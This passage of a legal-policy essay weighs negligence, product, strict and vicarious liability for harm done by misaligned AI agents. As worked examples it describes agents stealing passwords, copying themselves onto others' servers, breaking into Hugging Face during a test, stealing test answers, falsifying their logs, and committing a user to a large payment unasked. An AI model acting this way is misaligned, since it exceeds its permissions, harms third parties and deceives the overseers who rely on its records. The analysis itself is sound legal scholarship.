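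Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right word for much of what goes wrong with a model. Developers write some parts of an AI system, such as the standing instructions that tell a chatbot to please its users, and a jury can sensibly ask whether different instructions would have been safer. But an automatic process sets the numbers inside the model. If the real complaint is that the developer tested too little, instructing jurors to compare designs may confuse them. Ramakrishnan is still open to a narrow form of strict liability for egregious behavior, such as encouraging a user's obviously psychotic delusions.

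### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that ruled in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

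The first major ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company argued that its app was a service, but the federal court in Florida ruled that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and programming the characters with human mannerisms. The court also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

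The court also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. She claimed that the underlying model was first built at Google. If other courts agree, a model's developer could be liable for defects in an app that another company builds on it.

The ruling is of limited help with misaligned behavior, because people at the company chose the features that Garcia complained about. If a well-designed app had unexpectedly produced the same messages, her claim would have been about the messages themselves, which the ruling doesn't cover. The court's reasoning should apply more easily to an agent that logs in to a server, because the victim is complaining about an action rather than an idea.

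No jury or appeals court tested the ruling. A January 7, 2026 filing shows that Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). After the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman had warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might offer plaintiffs "false hope".

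### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. On September 29, 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would make every AI system a product under federal law. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2025) also addresses Ramakrishnan's complaint about the word "design" by defining it to include the choice of training data, training and testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. Under that definition, a developer could not argue that misaligned behavior was outside the design just because nobody had planned it.

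Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect, for which the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". It is uncertain how much this strict liability claim would add, because the bill does not define what counts as such a defect. In design cases, a victim must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If courts also required this proof for the strict liability claim, the last ten victims in the accounting example would still lose.

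The bill covers financial injury, so the supplier's $80,000 would count as harm. But only individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. As a company, the supplier apparently could not sue for itself.

Under Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, so the 2026 break-ins would not be excluded by their date alone.

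By June 2026 the bill had not advanced beyond referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2025). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability to push companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

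### When nobody has sold the model

American product liability applies only when someone sells or commercially distributes a product. Ramakrishnan lists several ways a model could do serious harm without being sold or commercially distributed. Someone might steal it, or a developer might lend it to an outside tester whose staff misuse it. A developer might also publish the model for anyone to download. Product liability arguably applies if the developer does this for commercial advantage, but otherwise it almost certainly does not. EU rules differ most from American ones for models that a company uses only internally.

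| Situation | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells an agent | Applies if the court treats software as a product | Applies |
| A developer uses its model only internally | Does not apply | May apply if the first commercial use is in the EU |
| A developer gives its model away with no commercial purpose | Almost certainly does not apply | Does not apply to the developer, but does apply to a company that builds the model into a product it sells |
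| A thief takes an unreleased model | Does not apply | Does not apply to the theft |

The EU's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The directive also covers products that a company puts into service without first selling them, where putting into service means first using them in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". This could cover a developer that runs an unreleased model in a European office to write its own software, but it is unclear whether it covers a safety test. Members of the European Parliament who want new liability rules therefore have reason to mention testing, and Jahangir lists harm before commercial release among the issues that the recent incidents have brought into dispute.

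Product liability would not have helped Hugging Face. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased prototype. Others ran on a publicly available model, but OpenAI ran those copies itself and had not sold or distributed them. Even in Europe after December 9, Hugging Face could not claim, because it is a company and the agents took professional data. The AI LEAD Act has a similar gap. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, but its tests for a dangerous defect or design refer to the time of "sale or distribution".

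Courts could extend product liability to cover internal use and free releases. Ramakrishnan opposes this because product liability applies to everyone who passes a defective product along. If a developer's free release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a small app on the model and put it online could be liable too. He prefers negligence, which applies whether or not anyone sold the model, and he cites the escape of an internal model as a case that product liability does not cover. Under negligence, Hugging Face still could not recover most of its losses unless courts also accepted his proposed duty covering financial loss.

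## Strict liability and how much AI gets built and deployed

A developer that has taken both worthwhile precautions with its accounting agent should still expect ten break-ins in every ten million jobs, each costing a stranger $80,000. If it doubles its sales, it should expect twice as many. Under negligence law it owes nothing for any of them, so it has no financial reason to ask whether the extra jobs are worth the extra break-ins. Strict liability would make it pay every victim, however careful it had been.

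Economists distinguish the care level, which is how carefully someone does something, from the activity level, which is how much of it they do. For a driver, care includes speed and attention, while activity is the number of miles driven. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence law can make people careful but leaves them doing too much of whatever causes the harm.

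### Care and activity

Shavell starts with accidents between strangers in which only the injurer's behavior affects the risk. Let x be the injurer's care and y the amount of activity. Each unit of activity carries an expected loss to victims of l(x), which falls as care rises. The injurer's own benefit, after the cost of taking care, is a(x, y). Society's net benefit is then

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

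Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the whole loss, y × l(x). This leaves it with exactly W, so the choice that is best for the injurer is also best for society. Under negligence, the injurer takes the care that courts require and then pays nothing, which leaves it with a(x, y). It keeps increasing its activity until one more unit would bring it no benefit. For instance, careful drivers may go out on a whim because they won't be liable if they hit a pedestrian.

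For a business, the effect works through prices. Careful taxi drivers do not pay for the pedestrians they injure, so fares cover only the cost of the ride. People then take too many taxis, and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and demand falls.

The same reasoning applies to the accounting agent, but the effect would be tiny. The ten remaining break-ins cost 8 cents a job, so strict liability would raise the price by about 8 cents, and few customers would give up the agent over that. The developer would not become more careful either, because having a person watch every job would cost far more than the damages it prevented. The main effect of strict liability would be to compensate ten more victims.

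Whether the victims are customers also matters. Diners who know how often restaurant food makes people ill consider that risk when deciding whether to buy a meal. Shavell found that both rules lead to the right number of meals when customers are that well informed. But the supplier in the accounting case is not the developer's customer and never agreed to any risk. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives this as a main reason for liability, because strangers, unlike unhappy users, cannot switch to a competitor.

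The result is weaker when victims can also affect the risk. Shavell proved that no rule based on losses and levels of care can then give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. If AI developers paid for every break-in, other companies would have less reason to limit how much they connect to the internet. A court could still reduce the supplier's damages because its engineer left a password in public, which is a lapse in care, but it would not ask whether the supplier needed so many servers.

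So lawmakers have to choose whose activity is more important to limit. Shavell thinks this explains why the law already imposes strict liability on people who keep wild animals. Keeping a tiger is a distinctive activity that endangers neighbors who are only going about their lives. Running an internet server is now almost as ordinary as walking down a street, so the same reasoning favors strict liability for whoever deploys the agents.

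Shavell leaves out the costs of going to court and assumes that injurers can pay what they owe, which a developer might be unable to do after a catastrophe. His model also counts only the benefits to the injurer and its customers, a simplification that matters a great deal for AI.

### When no precaution helps

The activity level matters most when precautions do little to reduce the risk. When they remove nearly all of it, little harm is left for a company to ignore. But if no precaution reduces the risk, none passes Hand's test, so a company that takes none has not been careless, and negligence law has the same effect as no liability.

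Suppose a company can deploy a new agent in one industry after another, starting with the most profitable. The nth deployment is worth 100 − 10n to the company, in millions of dollars. Each deployment also carries an expected harm to strangers of $40 million, such as a 1% chance of a $4 billion accident, and no known precaution reduces it. If we treat n as continuous for simplicity, as if the company could stop partway through a deployment, the first n deployments are worth 100n − 5n² in total.

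- **Negligence:** The company never pays for the harm, so it continues until another deployment would be worth nothing, at n = 10. It gains $500 million, strangers lose $400 million, and society is $100 million better off.
- **Strict liability:** The company stops when another deployment would be worth only the $40 million it expects to pay, at n = 6. It gains $420 million before damages, strangers suffer $240 million in harm, and society is $180 million better off.

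The last four deployments bring the company $80 million and cost strangers $160 million. Strict liability prevents those four deployments without making any of the first six safer.

A court applying negligence law could reach the same result only by deciding that the company was careless to go beyond six deployments. Shavell doubts that courts could make such decisions well, because they would have to determine how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. In his model, courts can partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which discourages the activity by making it more expensive. But if care does not reduce the risk, the extra precautions do nothing except raise the activity's cost.

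### What counts as activity for an AI developer

Driving is easy to measure in miles, but an AI developer makes several choices that affect how much risk it creates, and courts would not treat them all alike.

| Choice | Why more of it can mean more harm | What a court would probably examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | A new model may have harmful tendencies that earlier ones lacked | How the company trained and tested the model, more than whether it should have trained another |
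| Users and jobs | Each job is another chance for the agent to overstep | Rarely the number of jobs |
| Autonomy | An agent with wide permissions can do more before anyone notices | Whether a particular permission or missing approval was careless |
| Internal tests | Agents can escape before the company has released anything | Whether the test was secure, more than whether to run it |

Shavell's reasoning about activity levels also implies that a company will make too little effort on anything else that helps prevent harm but that courts leave out of the standard of care. He gives research into safety technology as an example. If courts ask only whether a developer used the available methods, the developer has too little reason to invent better ones.

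In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Filan, Weil wants a developer that is unsure of a model's safety to consider holding it back for six months until better tools exist for examining it. A developer judged against today's best practice in a negligence case gains nothing by waiting. Under strict liability, it gains by avoiding damages it would otherwise have paid. It would still do too little safety research, since it gets nothing for making its competitors' models safer. Weil proposes prizes and government subsidies to encourage that research.

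Negligence law can deal with autonomy fairly well. The accounting firm chose to let its agent work overnight with a browser and a command line. The supplier's lawyer could point to a specific permission the firm should have withheld, and a jury could compare the inconvenience of withholding it with the harm it allowed. The lawyer would find it much harder to argue that the firm should have given the agent fewer reports to write.

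The number of agents running at once may be the most neglected choice. Shavell's basic model assumes that doubling an activity doubles the expected harm, although he notes that his conclusions don't depend on this. With AI agents, harm may grow faster than the number of agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared tools and stolen credentials that a lone agent would have had to find itself. If agents help one another, adding more of them also makes the existing ones more dangerous. A company that isn't liable for the harm has no reason to consider this added danger.

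The attack also shows how care and activity differ in an internal test. Letting the test continue on June 27 was a lapse in care that a jury could easily understand. Training a model to be persistent and testing how well it could hack with its safeguards off were choices about which activities to undertake. The attack would not have happened without those choices, but a plaintiff would find it harder to persuade a court that they were careless.

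### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, including blasting. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed adding the training and deployment of advanced AI systems. The test for doing so comes from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarizes the law that courts have made. Judges do not have to follow the Restatements but often do. Under the current version, the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if:

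1. it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
2. it is not in common usage.

The older Second Restatement, which many states still use, has judges weigh six factors: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Under either version, a judge rather than a jury decides whether an activity qualifies.

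Weil argues that developers are creating powerful systems they do not understand and that nobody has solved the technical problem of making them safe, so even the best available methods may not be enough. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar point by comparing advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste, which remain hazardous even when everybody takes reasonable care.

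The break-ins of 2026 support only part of this case. They show that agents can escape from experienced developers, but the victims mainly lost money, time and private data, and the test requires a risk of physical harm. An agent that opens valves in a water supply plainly creates that risk, unlike one that writes quarterly reports. Even if a court declared all frontier AI abnormally dangerous, the supplier would probably recover nothing, because its loss was only financial.

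It is also uncertain how much risk remains when developers take reasonable care. A developer could cite the sharp drop in break-ins that OpenAI measured under ChatGPT's standard setup to argue that care works and strict liability is unnecessary. But that argument would hurt the developer in a negligence case if it had not used such a setup.

Another difficulty is that the activity must be uncommon. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, supplying electricity is common usage even when a single company supplies a whole town, because the wires reach almost every building. A judge could also find common usage in the case of a popular chatbot, though not an experimental model that never leaves the developer's offices. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers will soon be able to build models with dangerous capabilities,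 which will make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, since it exempts common activities from strict liability however dangerous they are. If courts keep it, AI developers could escape strict liability once enough of them were building dangerous models, even though the total harm would then be greater than when only a few did.

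Ramakrishnan also points out that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. According to the Third Restatement, the danger of guns comes from their improper use, not from their sale. That reasoning protects a developer whose customer misuses a model, but it fits misaligned behavior poorly, because nobody misused the accounting agent. Many developers also do more than sell their models, since they run them on their own computers.

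Legislatures can avoid all these questions by passing a law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a model bill for American states. The bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) declares developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. It also bars developers from arguing in their defense that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a summary published with the bill, gives as its main example a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Because the bill covers only catastrophic harm, victims of ordinary break-ins would still depend on negligence law.

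### Can releasing a model be careless?

The case for strict liability is stronger if negligence law cannot hold developers liable for the decision to release a model. Weil gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was necessary or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts likewise to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety methods, but not whether they should have built such a system.

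In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil says that some failures come from behavior "that current science cannot predict or prevent". In his view, negligence law "has no purchase" on these failures because no court can name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out.

Ramakrishnan replies that a developer can be careless in deciding to release a dangerous model at all. He considers it largely a choice of words whether to call the release a matter of activity or of care, and finds "care" more natural. He accepts that hardly any judge would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer route because it was prettier, but he attributes this to social norms under which a good deal of unnecessary driving is acceptable. There is no similar norm under which a company may release a model that could do serious harm merely because the harm is hard to predict.

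He cites two court decisions in support. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of an English ground and hit a woman on the road. Lord Reid wrote that if a club could not play without creating a substantial risk, cricket "should not be played there at all". He also thought it would be wrong to consider how difficult precautions were. Reid's view directly contradicts Weil's claim, although the woman lost her case because balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years. In 1977, an English appeals court found a village club negligent when balls kept landing on a neighbor's property, even though the club had built its fence as high as was practical.

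In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the estate of a woman who died after taking a diet drug sued the drug's manufacturer. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". The victim does not have to name a missing test or warning, because the company could have met its duty only by not selling the drug.

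These cases show that Weil's claim overstates the law. But they concern products and activities that should not have gone ahead at all, whereas Shavell's problem is a worthwhile activity done too much. In the example above, ten deployments bring the company $500 million and cause $400 million of harm. A jury asking whether releasing the agent was reasonable might well say yes, because the benefits exceed the harm. It would find the last four deployments unreasonable only if it considered them separately.

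A jury might do that if the seventh deployment were in hospitals, with its own launch date and safety review. It would be much less likely to do so if the company merely signed up more customers for the same service. So negligence law can probably stop the release of a model that is too dangerous for anyone to use, but it has little effect on how widely a company sells a model that is dangerous and useful.

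The rest of this disagreement is about how judges and juries will behave. Ramakrishnan expects jurors to have little patience with a developer that calls its model's theft unpreventable. That seems plausible for a theft or a child's suicide. But a judge can stop a case before it reaches the jury. The Third Restatement's commentary allows judges to rule that there was no duty of care when a plaintiff claims that simply making a product was negligent. Ramakrishnan himself wants judges to dismiss many claims early when a trial might discourage useful AI. He is thinking mainly of claims about misuse and ordinary information. Still, the more readily judges dismiss claims about what a developer chose to release, the closer the law will come to Weil's description of it.

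### Benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they receive only part of the benefit. For example, if a model finds a flaw in widely used software, all its users become safer, including those who have never paid the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks such benefits are especially large for AI models because they have so many uses.

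Suppose each deployment in the earlier example also gives outsiders $30 million in benefits they do not pay for. The company still stops at ten deployments under negligence and six under strict liability, because it earns nothing from those benefits. The best number for society is now nine, because the ninth deployment is worth $10 million to the company and $30 million to outsiders, which together equal the $40 million harm.

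| Deployments (all amounts in $ millions) | Worth to company | Harm to strangers | Gain to outsiders | Net, ignoring outsiders' gain | Net, including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (strict liability) | 420 | 240 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| 9 | 495 | 360 | 270 | 135 | 405 |
| 10 (negligence) | 500 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Negligence now does better than strict liability, $400 million to $360 million. It allows one deployment that should not happen, which costs society $5 million, while strict liability prevents three that should, which costs society $45 million.

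In this example, strict liability is better if outsiders gain less than $20 million per deployment, which is half the harm, and negligence is better if they gain more. The threshold is exactly half because the example assumes that the value of deployments falls in a straight line. But under any realistic assumption, someone choosing between the rules needs to know how the outside benefits compare with the harm, and neither side has measured the benefits or the harm.

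Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm and carry on at roughly the same pace. In 1880 an English judge said much the same about a steam engine whose sparks had set fire to a haystack: if the engine could not earn enough to pay for the damage, it was "mischievous to the public". This argument works for benefits that someone pays for. In the example, the deployments between six and nine benefit society, but the company and its customers do not gain enough from them to cover the damages.

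The government could make up the difference with a subsidy. If it paid the company $30 million per deployment and also held it strictly liable, the company would choose nine deployments. Shavell considers this combination right in principle, and Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for kinds of AI development that benefit the public. A tax could similarly correct the outcome under a negligence rule. If careful companies faced no liability but paid a tax of $10 million per deployment, the company would also choose nine.

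Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such payments for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also points out that a general subsidy would not affect a developer's decisions about particular kinds of answers. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine, and the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves. Even a heavily subsidized developer would save money by training the chatbot to refuse such questions, even though most people ask them for good reasons. Only a subsidy for answering them would offset that incentive. Liability can drive useful products off the market, and Ramakrishnan thinks it has probably done so with some vaccines.

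But many of his examples involve benefits to the person using the model, such as a correct diagnosis, and users can pay for those. If a diagnosis is worth far more to patients than the expected damages, the developer can raise its price and keep offering it. The objection is stronger when a developer gives its model away, because it then has no price to raise, and when the benefit spreads well beyond the users, as with finding security flaws or publishing research. It is weak for the accounting agent, because the firm's client pays for the quarterly report and hardly anyone else gains from it.

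Benefits to others may matter most for internal tests. When a developer tests what its agents can do and publishes the results, other companies can prepare. If strict liability made the developer pay for any harm from such tests, it might run fewer of them, and the public would learn less. A negligence rule has a further advantage here, because better isolation can greatly reduce the risk of a test. When precautions are that effective, requiring companies to take them achieves most of what strict liability could.

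Because outside benefits vary so much between uses, a single rule for all AI is hard to defend. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying strict liability in all cases. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation based on the use and the type of harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a no-fault compensation program, similar to workers' compensation, for some uses but not for AI that gives financial or legal advice.

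### Which question matters most

The outcome in the example also depends heavily on juries. Suppose jurors could judge every deployment perfectly and would find the company careless whenever the harm exceeded all the benefits. To avoid liability, the company would stop at nine deployments if outsiders gained $30 million from each, and at six if they gained nothing.

| Net value to society, in $ millions | No outside benefits | Outside benefits of 30 per deployment |
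|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if jurors never question a deployment | 100 | 400 |
| Negligence, if jurors judge every deployment perfectly | 180 | 405 |
| Strict liability | 180 | 360 |

Whether jurors examine the decision to deploy hardly matters if outside benefits are large, but matters a great deal if there are none. In the second case, strict liability gives the ideal result without relying on jurors. The size of the outside benefits is therefore a more basic question than the legal one about releases, which takes up much of Weil and Ramakrishnan's argument.

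The figures don't show who bears the loss. Under negligence, people harmed by reasonable deployments would get nothing, even if jurors judged every case perfectly. Strict liability would compensate all of them without anyone having to find or invent a human failing. That may be enough to justify strict liability for someone who cares mainly about compensating these victims, even if it discourages some useful deployments.

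The two scholars disagree less about misaligned behavior than about AI liability in general. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases such as one in which a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent commits fraud and then hides the evidence. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Victims would not have to show what the developer should have done differently.

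Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence, but he thinks that strict liability limited to clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objection about outside benefits. Because he sees such malfunctions as a sign of negligence, he expects the rule to apply mostly to developers who should pay anyway. But when no precaution would have helped, a developer can reduce what it pays only by deploying less. Outsiders then lose the benefits of those deployments, as they would under a broader rule.

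## Treating the AI as an agent whose acts belong to someone

If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer chose a good driver, trained him well and maintained the van. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, which means that one party is liable for another's wrong. Someone must still have done wrong, but it can be the driver alone.

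This approach looks promising for misaligned behavior, because the supplier in the accounting case could base a claim on what the agent did, whether or not anyone at the firm or the developer was careless. Several scholars propose making developers and users vicariously liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. That would be new law, because an AI system is currently a legal object, and an object cannot commit a wrong. The standard legal definition of an agent, which Riedl and Desai quote, also requires the agent to consent to act for the principal (the person it works for), and software does not consent to anything.

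Riedl and Desai write that human and software agents also differ in whether they can pay when they overspend. A human agent who has permission to spend $100 on shipping and spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. A software agent has no money, so the principal or the other party to the deal bears the whole cost.

### On a frolic of its own

An employer is not liable for everything an employee does. In an English case from 1834, a judge told the jury that a master is not liable for a servant who takes the master's cart "on a frolic of his own". The master is still liable if the servant only makes a detour while on the master's business. The current American Restatement of Agency, which Ramakrishnan cites, treats an act as outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer".

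An employee can break the employer's rules without being on a frolic. In 1862, an English court held a London bus company liable after one of its drivers pulled across the road to block a rival's bus. The company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver was trying to win passengers for it.

The accounting agent that takes a password to finish the report resembles the bus driver, because it uses a forbidden means to do its job. If it were an employee, the firm would be liable. If the agent instead keeps the password and runs copies of itself on the supplier's server, it is on a frolic, acting outside its job. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. Most of the agents were trying to pass the test, but a pass obtained by stealing the answers was useless to OpenAI, which wanted to measure their skill. They were more like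 a salesman who invents sales to earn a bonus. Vicarious liability therefore works fairly well when an agent uses unauthorized means to do its job, but badly when it pursues a goal nobody assigned, which is the more alarming case.

Some American courts use a broader test. In 1968, a federal appeals court held the government liable for a drunken Coast Guard sailor who opened the valves of a dry dock on the way back to his ship. He was not serving the Coast Guard in any way, but the judges thought harm of this sort was a characteristic risk of its activities. A developer whose own safety plan discusses rogue agents would have difficulty denying that they are a characteristic risk of its business.

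Even under the narrower test, a frolic would free the developer only from vicarious liability. An employer can still be liable for hiring or supervising someone carelessly, and a developer could still face claims for negligence or a defective product. California's ban on the autonomy defense might also prevent the developer from relying on the frolic. But the victim of an AI agent's frolic is worse off than the victim of an employee's frolic, because an employee can be sued and an AI agent cannot.

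### Sorting an agent's acts by its log

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the idea of a frolic to free the user, but not the developer, from liability. Yao sorts dealings between people and AI systems into three types, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people make and share plans.

- **Tool use:** The person controls each step, as with a search engine. The ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
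- **Joint planning:** Either the person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI recommends something and the person carries it out, like a lawyer who files a brief with cases a chatbot invented.
- **Autonomous drift:** The AI replaces the goal with one that nobody gave it. This is the frolic. The user owes nothing, and the developer is strictly liable for designing a system that could drift without checking back.

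A court would classify the particular step that did the harm, using the log of the agent's messages, commands and written reasoning. Yao's main worked case comes from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The court would check four things:

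1. Did a person set a goal? Heyneman did, by asking for access to Davos.
2. Does a chain of subgoals or commands connect the goal to the harmful step? It does if the log shows that the agent chose sponsorship as a way in.
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions? A request for meetings does not normally authorize a five-figure payment.
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation? It apparently did.

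Yao concludes that Heyneman and the agent planned jointly, but that the agent used a means Heyneman had not authorized. Heyneman resembles a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The company that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent sign contracts at its own discretion, he would bear part of the loss.

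By the same analysis, the accounting agent's login was also joint planning, and most of the liability would fall on the developer or the integrator. The comparison with a contractor is doubtful here because American courts mainly consider whether the client has the right to control the work, even if the client never uses that right. A firm that can read every step an agent takes and stop it at any moment has far more control than someone who hires a builder. If giving only a goal were enough to avoid liability, the firm would be liable for a bookkeeper's login but not for an agent's.

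The log is also weaker evidence than it looks, because although the commands in it are fairly reliable, the subgoals are the agent's own description of what it was doing. An agent that copied itself onto the supplier's server could write that it needed a backup in case something interrupted the report, which would make drift look like joint planning. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records. Yao would hold missing or doctored logs against the company responsible for keeping them. That deters companies from hiding evidence, but it doesn't help a court when a complete log contains a false reason.

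Where an agent really has drifted, the victim must rely on strict product liability. In the United States, that would probably not cover an unsold prototype that broke into another company's systems during a test.

### Whose agent, and careful by what standard?

Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has one advantage over negligence: it could cover fraud and other deliberate wrongs that cause only financial loss. But he rejects it as the main rule for AI, partly because a court would have to decide whether the machine itself had behaved wrongly.

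Deciding whether a model acted wrongfully is easy when it does something that would be deliberate wrongdoing in a person, such as hiring a hitman. It is much harder when the complaint is that the model was careless. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis may not have weighed any risks in a way that a court could examine. The court could compare the model's error rate with that of human doctors, but once most doctors use the same model, its error rate becomes the standard, so the model can never fall below that standard. There is also no obvious group of humans to compare with a general assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down.

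Liability can also depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, it was arguably careless. If it copied the answer from a database its developer had attached, it may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would then escape vicarious liability despite having chosen the bad database. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should instead examine whether the developer took reasonable care.

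This objection matters less for misaligned behavior than for ordinary mistakes. Courts already recognize stealing a password, committing fraud and falsifying records as wrongs, and they do not need an error rate to decide that the accounting agent should not have logged in as someone else.

Ramakrishnan's other objection, about the principal's identity, is more serious. A testing firm may have missed a model's tendency to commit fraud, or a data supplier may have caused it, but the model does not work for either of them. It also does not work for its developer once a stranger has downloaded it, just as a young man does not work for the charity that trained him for a job.

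When a model runs on the developer's computers and carries out a customer's request, both the developer and the customer could be considered principals. Courts have faced a similar problem when one employer lends a worker to another. In a 1946 case before Britain's House of Lords, a harbor authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a cargo company, and the driver injured someone. The Lords held the authority liable because the company told the driver what to move, but not how to work the crane. By that reasoning, the developer would be liable for the accounting agent's acts, since the developer's training largely determined how the agent did the job. But the firm also influenced the agent's methods by choosing its permissions, so a court could reasonably hold both liable.

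### Tigers, dogs and horses

The law on animals avoids both difficulties by placing liability on whoever keeps the animal. If a tiger injures someone, a court does not need to decide whether the tiger behaved reasonably or was acting on its owner's business. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that animals can act but cannot break the law, which is why the old practice of putting them on trial seems strange today.

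How strict a keeper's liability is depends on the animal's species. Under the American rule, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if people have not generally domesticated its kind and it is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The keeper of a tame animal is strictly liable only if the keeper knows or has reason to know that this particular animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind. Otherwise the victim must prove negligence. People sometimes say that every dog gets one free bite, but many states now make owners liable for the first.

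The rule for tame animals makes owners liable if they knew the animal was dangerous, even if they weren't careless. The owner of a dog that has bitten before must pay for the next bite even if the dog escaped from a well-built kennel. A developer that expects a hundred break-ins is in a similar position. It cannot claim that each copy of its model has a clean record, because the copies are all alike.

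The developer can answer that the tendency must be abnormal. If every lab's agents sometimes overstep, overstepping is normal for the kind. That would suggest treating agents as wild animals, but most agents are unlikely to injure anyone physically.

English law deals with this better. In 2003, the House of Lords heard a case about horses that had panicked for an unknown reason, broken out of their field and caused a car crash. The owners had not been careless, and bolting is normal for a frightened horse, but the judges held the owners strictly liable because horses bolt only in particular circumstances and the owners knew this. An AI agent that behaves well until something blocks its task closely resembles such a horse.

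However, the analogy gives little guidance on the developer's role. Breeders are not normally liable for dogs they have sold, but the developer's computers still run the accounting agent, so its keeper might be the firm, the developer, or both. The American rules also cover only physical harm, so the supplier would again be unable to recover its $80,000.

### Requiring the AI itself to obey the law

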